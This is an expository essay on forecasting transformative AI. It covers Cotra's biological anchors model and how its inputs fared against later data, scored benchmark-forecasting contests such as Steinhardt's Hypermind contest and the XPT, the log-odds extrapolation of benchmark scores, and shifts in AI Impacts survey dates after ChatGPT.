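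| Anchor | Assumption | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one person growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
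| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all ancestral nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors count operations directly. A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second for 32 years performs about 10²⁴ operations, only three times as many as GPT-3's training used. Cotra raised this estimate by a factor of about 1,000, partly because machines need far more examples than people do. For evolution, she assumed that the average ancestor had the nervous system of a tiny worm and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. Together they performed perhaps 3 × 10²⁴ operations a second, which comes to 10⁴¹ over a billion years.

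She also ruled out amounts of computation that companies had already used. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar took about 10²³ operations to train and did not have a transformative effect. She reasoned that if slightly more computation had been enough to train a transformative system, some company would probably have paid for it. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, but under 5% of any other anchor's.

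Her weights are judgments, as she acknowledges. The median falls within the medium-horizon anchor, with 35% of the weight on anchors that require less computing power and 35% on anchors that require more or on none of the anchors.

### When would it be affordable?

Three trends determine how much effective compute a developer can buy. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation required every two to three years. She expected spending to rise quickly until 2025, when the largest training run would cost about $1 billion, and then to double every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced her work, derives this ceiling by assuming that a whole project costs five times as much as its final training run.

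A simplified version shows how the parts fit together. If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, the three trends multiply to

2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5) ≈ 1.32 × 1.41 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5

Effective compute then grows about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.39 orders of magnitude. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations (10²³·⁵) in mid-2020, a requirement of 10ˣ operations is met after

(*x* − 23.5) ÷ 0.39 years

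Each additional order of magnitude in the requirement therefore delays the date by about 2.6 years. The medium-horizon anchor, with *x* at 34.5, gives 28 years, or 2048. The lifetime anchor gives 2032 and the evolution anchor 2065, a gap of 33 years between requirements that differ by 13 orders of magnitude. This version leaves out the rapid rise in spending before 2025 and the later ceilings, which would shift the dates in opposite directions.

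Cotra's full model gave an 8% chance that TAI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Other settings she considered defensible gave very different results. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her chances of TAI by 2036 as 2% in a conservative case, 18% in her best guess and 45% in an aggressive case. The median in the conservative case was 2090.

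### The 2022 revision

Two years later, Cotra had shortened her median forecast for TAI by a decade. Convergence Analysis reports her new probabilities as 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had given 15% by 2036. Under Bayes' rule, going from 15% to 35% means treating the new evidence and arguments as about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

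The main change was that she thought AI would need fewer abilities. She had pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She now thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon help to build the rest. This also weakened the case for long horizons. She had expected that an AI would need long training examples to learn how to master unfamiliar skills efficiently, but an AI that writes code for machine-learning experiments might not need that ability.

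Other reasons for an earlier date concerned the inputs. A dollar bought almost ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated, which moves the date in the simplified model about two and a half years earlier. She had also extended research trends at a fixed rate, although profitable AI products would attract more investment and AI might speed up the research. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, and some benchmark results had come faster than forecasters expected. A new scaling law supported a later date because it implied that an AI model of a given size needed more training data than she had assumed, but she considered the arguments for a later date much weaker.

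Some readers objected to the shape of the new forecast, which put the chance of success at almost 4% a year between 2036 and 2040 but only 1% a year from then until 2050. Cotra replied that spending could not keep growing so fast for decades, so the chance of success should be concentrated in the years of rapid growth. One reader agreed that growth would slow at some point, but said her numbers made sense only if she was fairly sure it would slow around 2040, and that allowing for uncertainty about the date would give a smoother curve.

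She also acknowledged that social pressure could bias her forecast. A large revision would make her earlier judgment look worse, which gave her a reason to update too slowly. But most of her social circle believed in short timelines, and for two years she had constantly heard that hers were too long. She did not know how to correct for either influence.

### Do brains tell us anything?

In 2021, Yudkowsky objected to forecasting AGI from estimates of the brain's computing power. He argued that a design different from the brain's might need far more or far fewer operations. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive in the year computers can first draw 20 watts. He had in mind failures like Moravec's forecast, which gave a date of 2010 and was wrong.

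Yudkowsky also expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant. Cotra's model allows for steady improvements in algorithms, but a change as large as the one from failed flying machines to working aeroplanes doesn't fit a smooth curve. The blogger Scott Alexander observes in *Bio Anchors*, an essay on the debate, that these two arguments mostly add uncertainty in both directions. But Yudkowsky argued that AI would come earlier than the model implied, because if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

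The best defence of the method is that it was meant to give an upper bound on when TAI will arrive. Training one enormous model with familiar methods is an expensive way to get TAI. If that approach would work by a certain date, a cleverer one could only bring the date forward, so Epoch AI calls the result a "soft upper bound". *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, argues that most of Yudkowsky's critique concerns assumptions about how TAI will be built that the report explicitly does not make.

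This defence works against the claim that AI might need a different design. It is less convincing for the evolution anchor, the one that requires the most computation. That estimate counts the operations of animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment, which could be enormous. The model also assumes that nothing outside AI research stops it. A government limit on chip production, for example, could delay AI past any bound based on when enough computation becomes affordable. And a bound around 2050 is not very informative if the true date is 2030, so Yudkowsky could accept the bound and still reject the median.

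### Two successors

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) removed the brain from the calculation. It starts with the 2022 scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla project, in which loss depends on the number of parameters *N* and the amount of training data *D*:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*E* is the part of text that no model could predict, and the excess over *E* measures how much the model's writing differs from human writing. Each word gives a judge a little more evidence about who wrote the text. To reach odds of ten to one, an ideal judge needs about 230 words if the excess is 0.01 per word (in natural-log units), and 23,000 words, about the length of a long research paper, if it is 0.0001.

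Epoch's central assumption is that if an AI could write a paper that an expert could not distinguish from a person's, it could also do the research behind it. Epoch uses the scaling law to estimate the computation required, and trends in price, spending and algorithms to estimate when such an AI will arrive. Real judges are less perceptive than ideal ones, so Epoch lowers its estimate of the computation required by applying a "human slowdown factor". The result is very sensitive to this factor and to the length of text chosen. The method uses a measured curve instead of a doubtful analogy, but forecasters must still judge what an AI at the end of the curve could do.

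Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy also uses the biological anchors to estimate how much computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, but it adds feedback. As AI in his model gradually takes over tasks, it attracts investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms. His central estimate was that going from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them would require 10,000 times as much effective compute. That would take ten years at the simplified example's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, but Davidson expected it to take about three with the feedback.

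### What happened to the inputs

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with later data. It relies on John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, for which Crox took most of his figures from Epoch AI. The table compares Cotra's best guesses with those figures and related estimates.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, 2025 | $1 billion | about $400 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 |
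| Growth in spending per run | doubling every 2 years after 2025 | about 2.5-fold a year |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3-fold a year | 1.35-fold to 1.6-fold a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year | about 3-fold a year |
| Effective compute | about 2.5-fold a year after 2025 | 10.7-fold a year |

Alexander considers the forecasts of spending and price impressive because they more or less anticipated the boom in data centres. He puts the expected growth in effective compute at 3.6-fold a year. Cotra's settings for the years after 2025 imply slower growth, but both figures are far below 10.7-fold. The largest error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress.

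Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models by Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI. In 2019 the best of these models matched the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 system, with 44 times less computation. The computation needed had therefore halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but not at a transformative model that doesn't yet exist. That adjustment moved her rate further from the later one, but it accounts for only about 30% of the gap between them on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the gap comes from the study's rate, which was already lower than the later one. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find, and that measured progress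 is much faster on harder tasks.

The later figure is also uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) tested important innovations in small models. Together with results from other research, these tests explained less than a hundredfold of the 22,000-fold gain estimated for 2012 to 2023. Much of the rest appears only at large scale. If so, the gain from better algorithms depends on how much computation is used, and "effective compute", which multiplies the two as if they were independent, is a rougher measure than it appears.

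In the simplified model, the later growth rate of 10.7-fold a year cuts the time needed to grow by one order of magnitude from 2.6 years to about one, and moves the medium-horizon anchor from 2048 to 2031. Correcting only algorithmic progress moves it to 2035. Switching from the short-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one changes the original date by 13 years. The growth rates influenced the forecast at least as much as the worm and genome comparisons that critics had concentrated on.

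Two critics noticed the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model, though complicated, depended on one or two trends, and remarked in passing that its estimate of algorithmic progress rested on very little evidence. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms were improving faster than the model assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it gave core trends fixed values instead of distributions. Farmer and Lafond's formula supports this second point. A trend measured over seven years and extended for thirty has a typical error about twelve times its one-year error, mostly from misjudging the rate.

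Alexander's report that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers overstates the effect of the growth rates. In Crox's calculation, faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He also assumed that the AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations and by itself gave 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028, and his range of scenarios averaged 2030. The 2.5% was a guess that he admitted was hard to support with data. The model's agreement with current opinion therefore depends partly on a new judgment about AI's abilities in 2024.

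A reader of Alexander's retrospective suggested that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date. Nobody can test this, but it is hard to dismiss given Cotra's own remarks about social pressure. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to stress-test such models, as they do climate models.

The median has not yet been scored. Alexander says a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", but he is comparing it with forecasters' current views. Cotra defined TAI as AI that would cause economic growth of 20% to 30% a year if people used it everywhere it was profitable. One defender of the report still considers a median around 2050 reasonable for TAI in this sense, and his own median is 2045.

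The requirement for training is even harder to check. At the later growth rate, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ operations around the end of 2024 without producing TAI. This counts against the lifetime anchor, which had only 5% of the weight. Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has also failed, because METR finds that AI already completes tasks much longer than a few seconds and the world has not been transformed. But METR measures the length of tasks an AI can finish, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples it needs in training, and Cotra expected that skills learned on short examples might carry over to long tasks. Even growing 10.7-fold a year, effective compute would not reach the short-horizon anchor's 10³² operations until about 2028.

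## The first scored contests on AI benchmarks, 2021 to 2025

Forecasters may have to wait decades to learn whether Cotra's median was right, but they can check some predictions of benchmark scores within about a year. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest to collect such predictions.

### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Three of them measure ability. MMLU is an exam in 57 subjects. MATH, which his own research group had released, is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can tell what is happening in a short video. The fourth benchmark measures robustness, using pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, that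 have been slightly altered to make the model misidentify them.

Between 60 and 70 forecasters took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. They gave probability distributions as well as point estimates. The table compares the crowd's estimates for June 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
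| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were above the crowd's 90% intervals. The other two results fell within theirs, and progress on robustness was slower than the crowd expected.

MATH was the biggest surprise. The best system in 2021 solved 6.9% of the problems, and the crowd expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found the last figure hard to believe, since he thought most people would score below 50%. At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model. The paper that introduced MATH found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and predicted that larger models alone would not be enough. Then Google released Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which solved 50.3% about three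 years earlier than the crowd had expected.

Google published Minerva's result on the day the question closed. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the previous record as 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The size of the miss was therefore partly luck. But the crowd also forecast far too little progress for the later years. The best score was 69.6% in June 2023, and by 2025 systems were solving over 97% of a 500-problem subset.

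The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark, spread over four years, came to about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU interval would have contained the result without that limit. For MATH, he was 90% sure the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

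Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score using software without the limit. Minerva's score in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast. Better pay and better software might have improved the MMLU forecast, but they probably would not have fixed the MATH forecast.

### Listing the sources of improvement

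Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the crowd, and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers expected slower progress still. He couldn't prove this because none of them had registered a forecast. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, after devoting one meeting of his research group to them.

The group looked at overall trends, as the Hypermind forecasters had, but also listed specific ways scores might improve and estimated how much each could add. For MATH, these included larger models, more training on mathematical text, better step-by-step reasoning, and better ways of choosing among several attempted answers. Steinhardt found it easy to imagine improvements like these adding 14 percentage points in total. His final forecast also drew on the trends, and its median was slightly above the actual score of 69.6%,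 which fell at his 41st percentile. On MMLU, GPT-4's 86.4% fell at his 66th percentile.

Steinhardt then checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had named most of the sources that mattered, but he had forgotten that developers usually also train larger models on more data. He had also forgotten that the next model to set the record might have less specialised mathematical training than Minerva, as it did.

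Hypermind's forecasters again badly underestimated progress on MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecast for the following year was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, would already give 74.2%. On MATH, Hypermind did better than Steinhardt, with a narrower distribution that still contained the result. Metaculus forecasters made predictions similar to Steinhardt's and did slightly better than him overall.

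Sarma and colleagues read the contest as showing that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments, continued to underestimate progress. The evidence for improvement is weak, because the expert "forecasts" Steinhardt had in mind for the first year came from hallway conversations, and his own second-year record covers only two questions. He also thought that AI experts in a larger tournament were doing better than its superforecasters, but that tournament asked about 2024, so in 2023 he could compare their answers only with a newer Metaculus forecast.

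### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the larger tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of disasters involving AI, nuclear weapons and disease, along with many nearer events. The organisers wanted to see whether people who are accurate over two years are also accurate over eight or thirty, according to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

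Participants went through four stages and made their first forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they next joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each superforecaster group then merged with an expert group, and everyone debated and revised their forecasts again. FRI offered prizes for accuracy on the questions due in 2024 and 2030. For the distant questions, which nobody could score in time, it rewarded people for predicting what others would forecast, and it also paid for persuasive written reasons. Few people changed their minds. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the question.

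By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group gave to what happened on four measures of AI progress. Of these, QuALITY tests understanding of long passages of text, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

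| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the 2025 Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but they were still surprised. If each row is scored as a yes/no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The four results were not independent, though, because better language models raised all of them.

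The superforecasters had already raised their forecasts. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only a few points above Minerva's score at about the time they answered. Steinhardt thinks that many of them had not heard of the result, and that some experts may have looked better simply because they knew about it.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. FRI measured accuracy in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual scores varied. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

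Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology. The median superforecaster thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert thought $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the median expert expected 600,000, but the actual figure was 10,000. As with AI, the experts predicted faster change than the superforecasters did, but here that made their errors larger. This explains how experts could be more accurate than superforecasters on AI benchmarks but not overall. It doesn't show that anyone is optimistic by temperament, because largely different experts answered the AI and climate questions.

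Neither group's typical member beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. FRI attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That was enough to slightly beat the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak, but not the trend rule.

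Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' estimates of long-term risk, so it is little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust. The next large batch of questions can be scored in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and AI experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

### Too slow on benchmarks, too fast elsewhere

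Metaculus had been collecting AI forecasts for longer, and its early record suggested the opposite bias. By mid-2021, 41 yes/no questions about whether an AI development would occur by a given date had resolved. The median forecaster's probabilities implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, accurate forecasts would have produced a count that low only about 2.5% of the time. The questions weren't fully independent, and most covered only a few months, so this is weak evidence that forecasters expected too much. Some questions resolved negatively because apparently nobody had tried to improve the score, or because a team met the technical target but didn't submit its work to a journal, as the question required.

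In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a more careful test from Metaculus, a tournament with 111 questions and prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. Forecasts on those questions showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but only because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computation and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that error could be due to chance.

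This may mean that AI was getting better at tests faster than it was attracting resources or affecting the economy, although some of the non-benchmark questions had little to do with AI ability. The computation questions, for example, tracked a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines lacked the graphics processors used to train AI. Counts of new papers over six months may reflect conference deadlines more than growth in research. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, too early to capture much of the wave of investment that followed.

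Accuracy in this tournament was modest. On Metaculus's scale for questions with a numerical answer, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Part of that gap may exist because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. In an earlier series from late 2019 and early 2020, a smaller group of top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions and showed no clear bias.

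### Why steady progress can look sudden

Benchmark scores are hard to forecast partly because they must stay between 0 and 100%, so they cannot keep rising by the same number of points every year. Suppose a test has a few easy problems, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. If a model's ability grows steadily, its score will rise slowly at first, then quickly as it starts solving the medium problems, then slowly again, forming an S-curve.

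Forecasters can straighten this curve by converting the score *p* to log-odds:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

Log-odds are negative below 50%, zero at 50% and positive above it. On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 18%:

ln(0.04/0.96) − ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.178 + 3.892 = 0.714

ln(0.18/0.82) − ln(0.10/0.90) = −1.516 + 2.197 = 0.681

The choice of scale matters a great deal for a new benchmark. Suppose the best score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, and a forecaster wants to know where it will be five years later. Extending the trend in percentage points gives

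4 + 5 × 2 = 14%

Extending it in log-odds gives

−3.178 + 5 × 0.714 ≈ 0.39

and converting back to a score gives 1/(1 + *e*^(−0.39)), or about 60%. A forecaster who uses points will conclude that the benchmark is safe for decades, while one who uses log-odds will expect models to pass the halfway mark within five years.

This explains some of the surprise about MATH, though not in the way one might expect. In log-odds, the Hypermind crowd's forecast was close to a straight line:

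| Year | Crowd's forecast | Log-odds | Actual best score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | 6.9% | −2.60 |
| 2022 | 12.7% | −1.93 | 50.3% | 0.01 |
| 2023 | 21% | −1.32 | 69.6% | 0.83 |
| 2024 | 31% | −0.80 | – | – |
| 2025 | 52% | 0.08 | over 97% on the subset | over 3.5 |

In 2021 Steinhardt thought the crowd was predicting accelerating progress, which he said "just seems wild to me". But measured in log-odds, the crowd expected fairly steady gains of 0.5 to 0.9 a year, or about 2.7 over four years. The shape of that forecast was reasonable, but progress was much faster than the crowd expected, with a gain of 2.6 in the first year alone.

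No choice of scale would have let forecasters in 2021 predict Minerva's result, because they had little more than a single low score to extrapolate from. Log-odds became more useful once there were more results. Between June 2022 and June 2023, the best MATH score rose by 19.3 points. Two more years at that rate would give 108%, which is impossible. The same rise was 0.82 in log-odds, and two more years at that rate would give 92%, which is possible but still too low if the 500-problem subset is a fair guide.

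Log-odds also need adjusting for a benchmark's realistic minimum and maximum scores. A model that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice test such as MMLU will score about 25%, so before converting a score to log-odds, a forecaster should work out what fraction of the way from 25% to 100% it is. If a benchmark contains faulty questions, its practical maximum may be below 100%.

### Other explanations for the misses

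Some people blame the low forecasts on a preference for the status quo, and the clearest evidence is from MMLU. The best score rose from about 44%, which GPT-3 reached in 2020, to 67.5% in June 2022. At the same average rate, it would have reached about 79% by June 2023, whether the rate is measured in points or in log-odds adjusted for guessing. Hypermind's median forecast was only 72.5%, so forecasters who had just seen a large jump expected a much smaller one. One participant suspected that the platform made this worse by displaying the current score beside each question, which would have pulled less informed forecasters towards it.

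But forecasters have also expected too much change. The XPT's participants overestimated progress in climate technology, and Metaculus's forecasters had earlier expected too many AI developments. The superforecasters may have become cautious for good reason, since their reputation rests mostly on short-range political and economic questions, where things often stay as they are. Even in the XPT, the "no change" rule was hard to beat, but caution made the superforecasters less accurate on the minority of questions about language models.

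Another explanation is that too few of the forecasters knew much about AI. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that only five to nine AI specialists answered the XPT's questions about AGI dates. About half of the tournament's experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of its superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. However, at least one participant had learned GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did, and he withdrew from that question.

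More specialists would probably have helped, though perhaps not very much. The experts gave the AI results higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, but their average for the four outcomes was still only 25%. In 2021 Steinhardt, the professor whose group had built MATH, was more sceptical than the Hypermind crowd. His forecasts improved a year later, after he had worked with his group to list the ways in which models might improve and had committed himself to numbers. He now thinks that experts can forecast well if they have some training and a reason to be accurate, though many make their intervals too narrow. Sarma and colleagues want regular tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, which would test his view.

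The contests may also have picked benchmarks on which scores were about to rise quickly. Researchers tend to build tests that current models fail but future ones might pass, and then many teams compete to improve the scores. Scores on such tests will rise faster than AI improves in general, which would fit the pattern on Metaculus, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but not economic effects. FRI's table is also selective, since all four rows concern language or mathematics, the areas where AI improved most. On the robustness benchmark in Steinhardt's contest, progress was slower than forecast.

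MATH is a poor example of this kind of selection, because its creators expected it to stay difficult. The forecasters also can't blame selection for their errors, because they knew which benchmarks they were predicting. They could have used earlier benchmarks as a reference class and checked how quickly scores rose after each one's release. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed this out only after Minerva, when it was easy to find a matching case. But a forecaster who had looked through such cases in 2021 would have had reason to give a score of 50% on MATH much more than a negligible chance.

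## How expected dates for human-level AI moved after ChatGPT

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, but the revisions to them show how forecasters respond to surprises. Two series of these forecasts began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and continued long after. One comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times, and the other from Metaculus, where forecasters have been answering two questions about AGI since 2020.

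### Four surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran the first one in 2016, writing to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. She asked when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Separately, she asked when machines could take over every occupation. Almost all the questions stayed the same from one survey to the next, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The table gives the year by which the researchers' combined forecasts put the chance of each event at 50%.

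| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years ahead | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The last row comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report on the results AI Impacts published in September 2026. For 2022, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first gave the date as 2059, but later accounts give 2060.

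AI Impacts calculates these dates from survey answers in which each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. It fits a curve to each person's answers, combines the curves, and takes the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the combining require judgment.

Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only one or two years earlier. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months before October 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier, to 2042, by December 2024. The researchers who gave the 2042 date had not seen any of the models of 2025 or 2026. More recent forecasts are not always earlier. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's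 panel put AGI at 2050, assuming that it arrives this century.

Taken at face value, older surveys show experts' dates moving later during the 2010s before they moved earlier, though the surveys questioned different people in different words. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and found that they saw an even chance of HLMI around 2040 to 2050. It used an easier definition, under which AI only has to match a typical person in most professions. Convergence Analysis lists two surveys with later dates. One from 2018 gave 2068 for AI that can do 99% of paid tasks, and one from 2019 gave 2060 for AI that can do 90% of them. The latest survey's date of 2042 is within the range that Müller and Bostrom's experts gave a dozen years before.

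### Tasks or occupations, years or probabilities

In each of the four surveys, researchers expected machines to master every occupation 56 to 104 years after they mastered every task, even though machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job. According to Portfolio, the team that ran the latest survey does not know why the gap is so large, but thinks differences in definition and wording may contribute.

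Convergence Analysis suspects that the word "automation" makes people think about when businesses will adopt the machines, even though Grace told respondents to consider only feasibility. The order of the questions may matter too. Grace asked about all occupations after a series of questions about particular jobs, which could have reminded people of jobs that are hard to automate. People who form an opinion on the spot are also easily swayed by wording, and Alexander says in *Through a Glass Darkly* that many of the respondents work on things like computer vision or robot arms and may never have thought about human-level AI in these terms.

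Grace also asked for forecasts in two forms, either naming a probability and asking for the year or naming a year and asking for the probability. The answers should have agreed, but often did not. For one image-recognition skill, researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 2020 when asked for the year with a 50% chance, but also gave 50% when asked about 2026, a difference of six years.

The 2016 answers also conflict with one another. Researchers gave 2061 for machines that can do every task, but 2066 for one of those tasks, proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals.

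One response is to treat HLMI and the automation of every occupation as imperfect measures of the same event and pool the two sets of answers, as Adamczewski does. The pooled answers give a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This wide range reflects what the researchers said more fairly than the single date of 2047.

The wording of the question affects how much the expected dates shift between surveys, as well as the dates themselves. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for automating every occupation moved 26 years later, while the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved slightly earlier. After 2022 both moved earlier, the date for every occupation by 66 years and the HLMI date by 18. Researchers clearly came to expect human-level AI sooner after ChatGPT, but the surveys don't reliably show how much sooner.

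### Grading the milestones

Grace also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023, when AI had reached some of the milestones and the expected dates for others had passed. He concedes that judging when AI first managed something is often subjective.

The 2016 researchers did well. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year Alexander says it did. By his count, six milestones came earlier than they expected and six came later or had not come at all. By the dates he prints, seven or eight belong in the late group, depending on whether a half-year miss counts. The researchers were badly wrong only once, when they were 90% sure that AI would by then have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

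The researchers surveyed in 2022 did much worse. By 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than they had expected. For eight of the nine, they had given less than a 10% chance of success that early. AI had even reached some of them before the survey. A program called Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but the researchers expected that to happen in 2027. They may have assumed that Grace wouldn't ask about something AI had already done, and so must mean something harder. That doesn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

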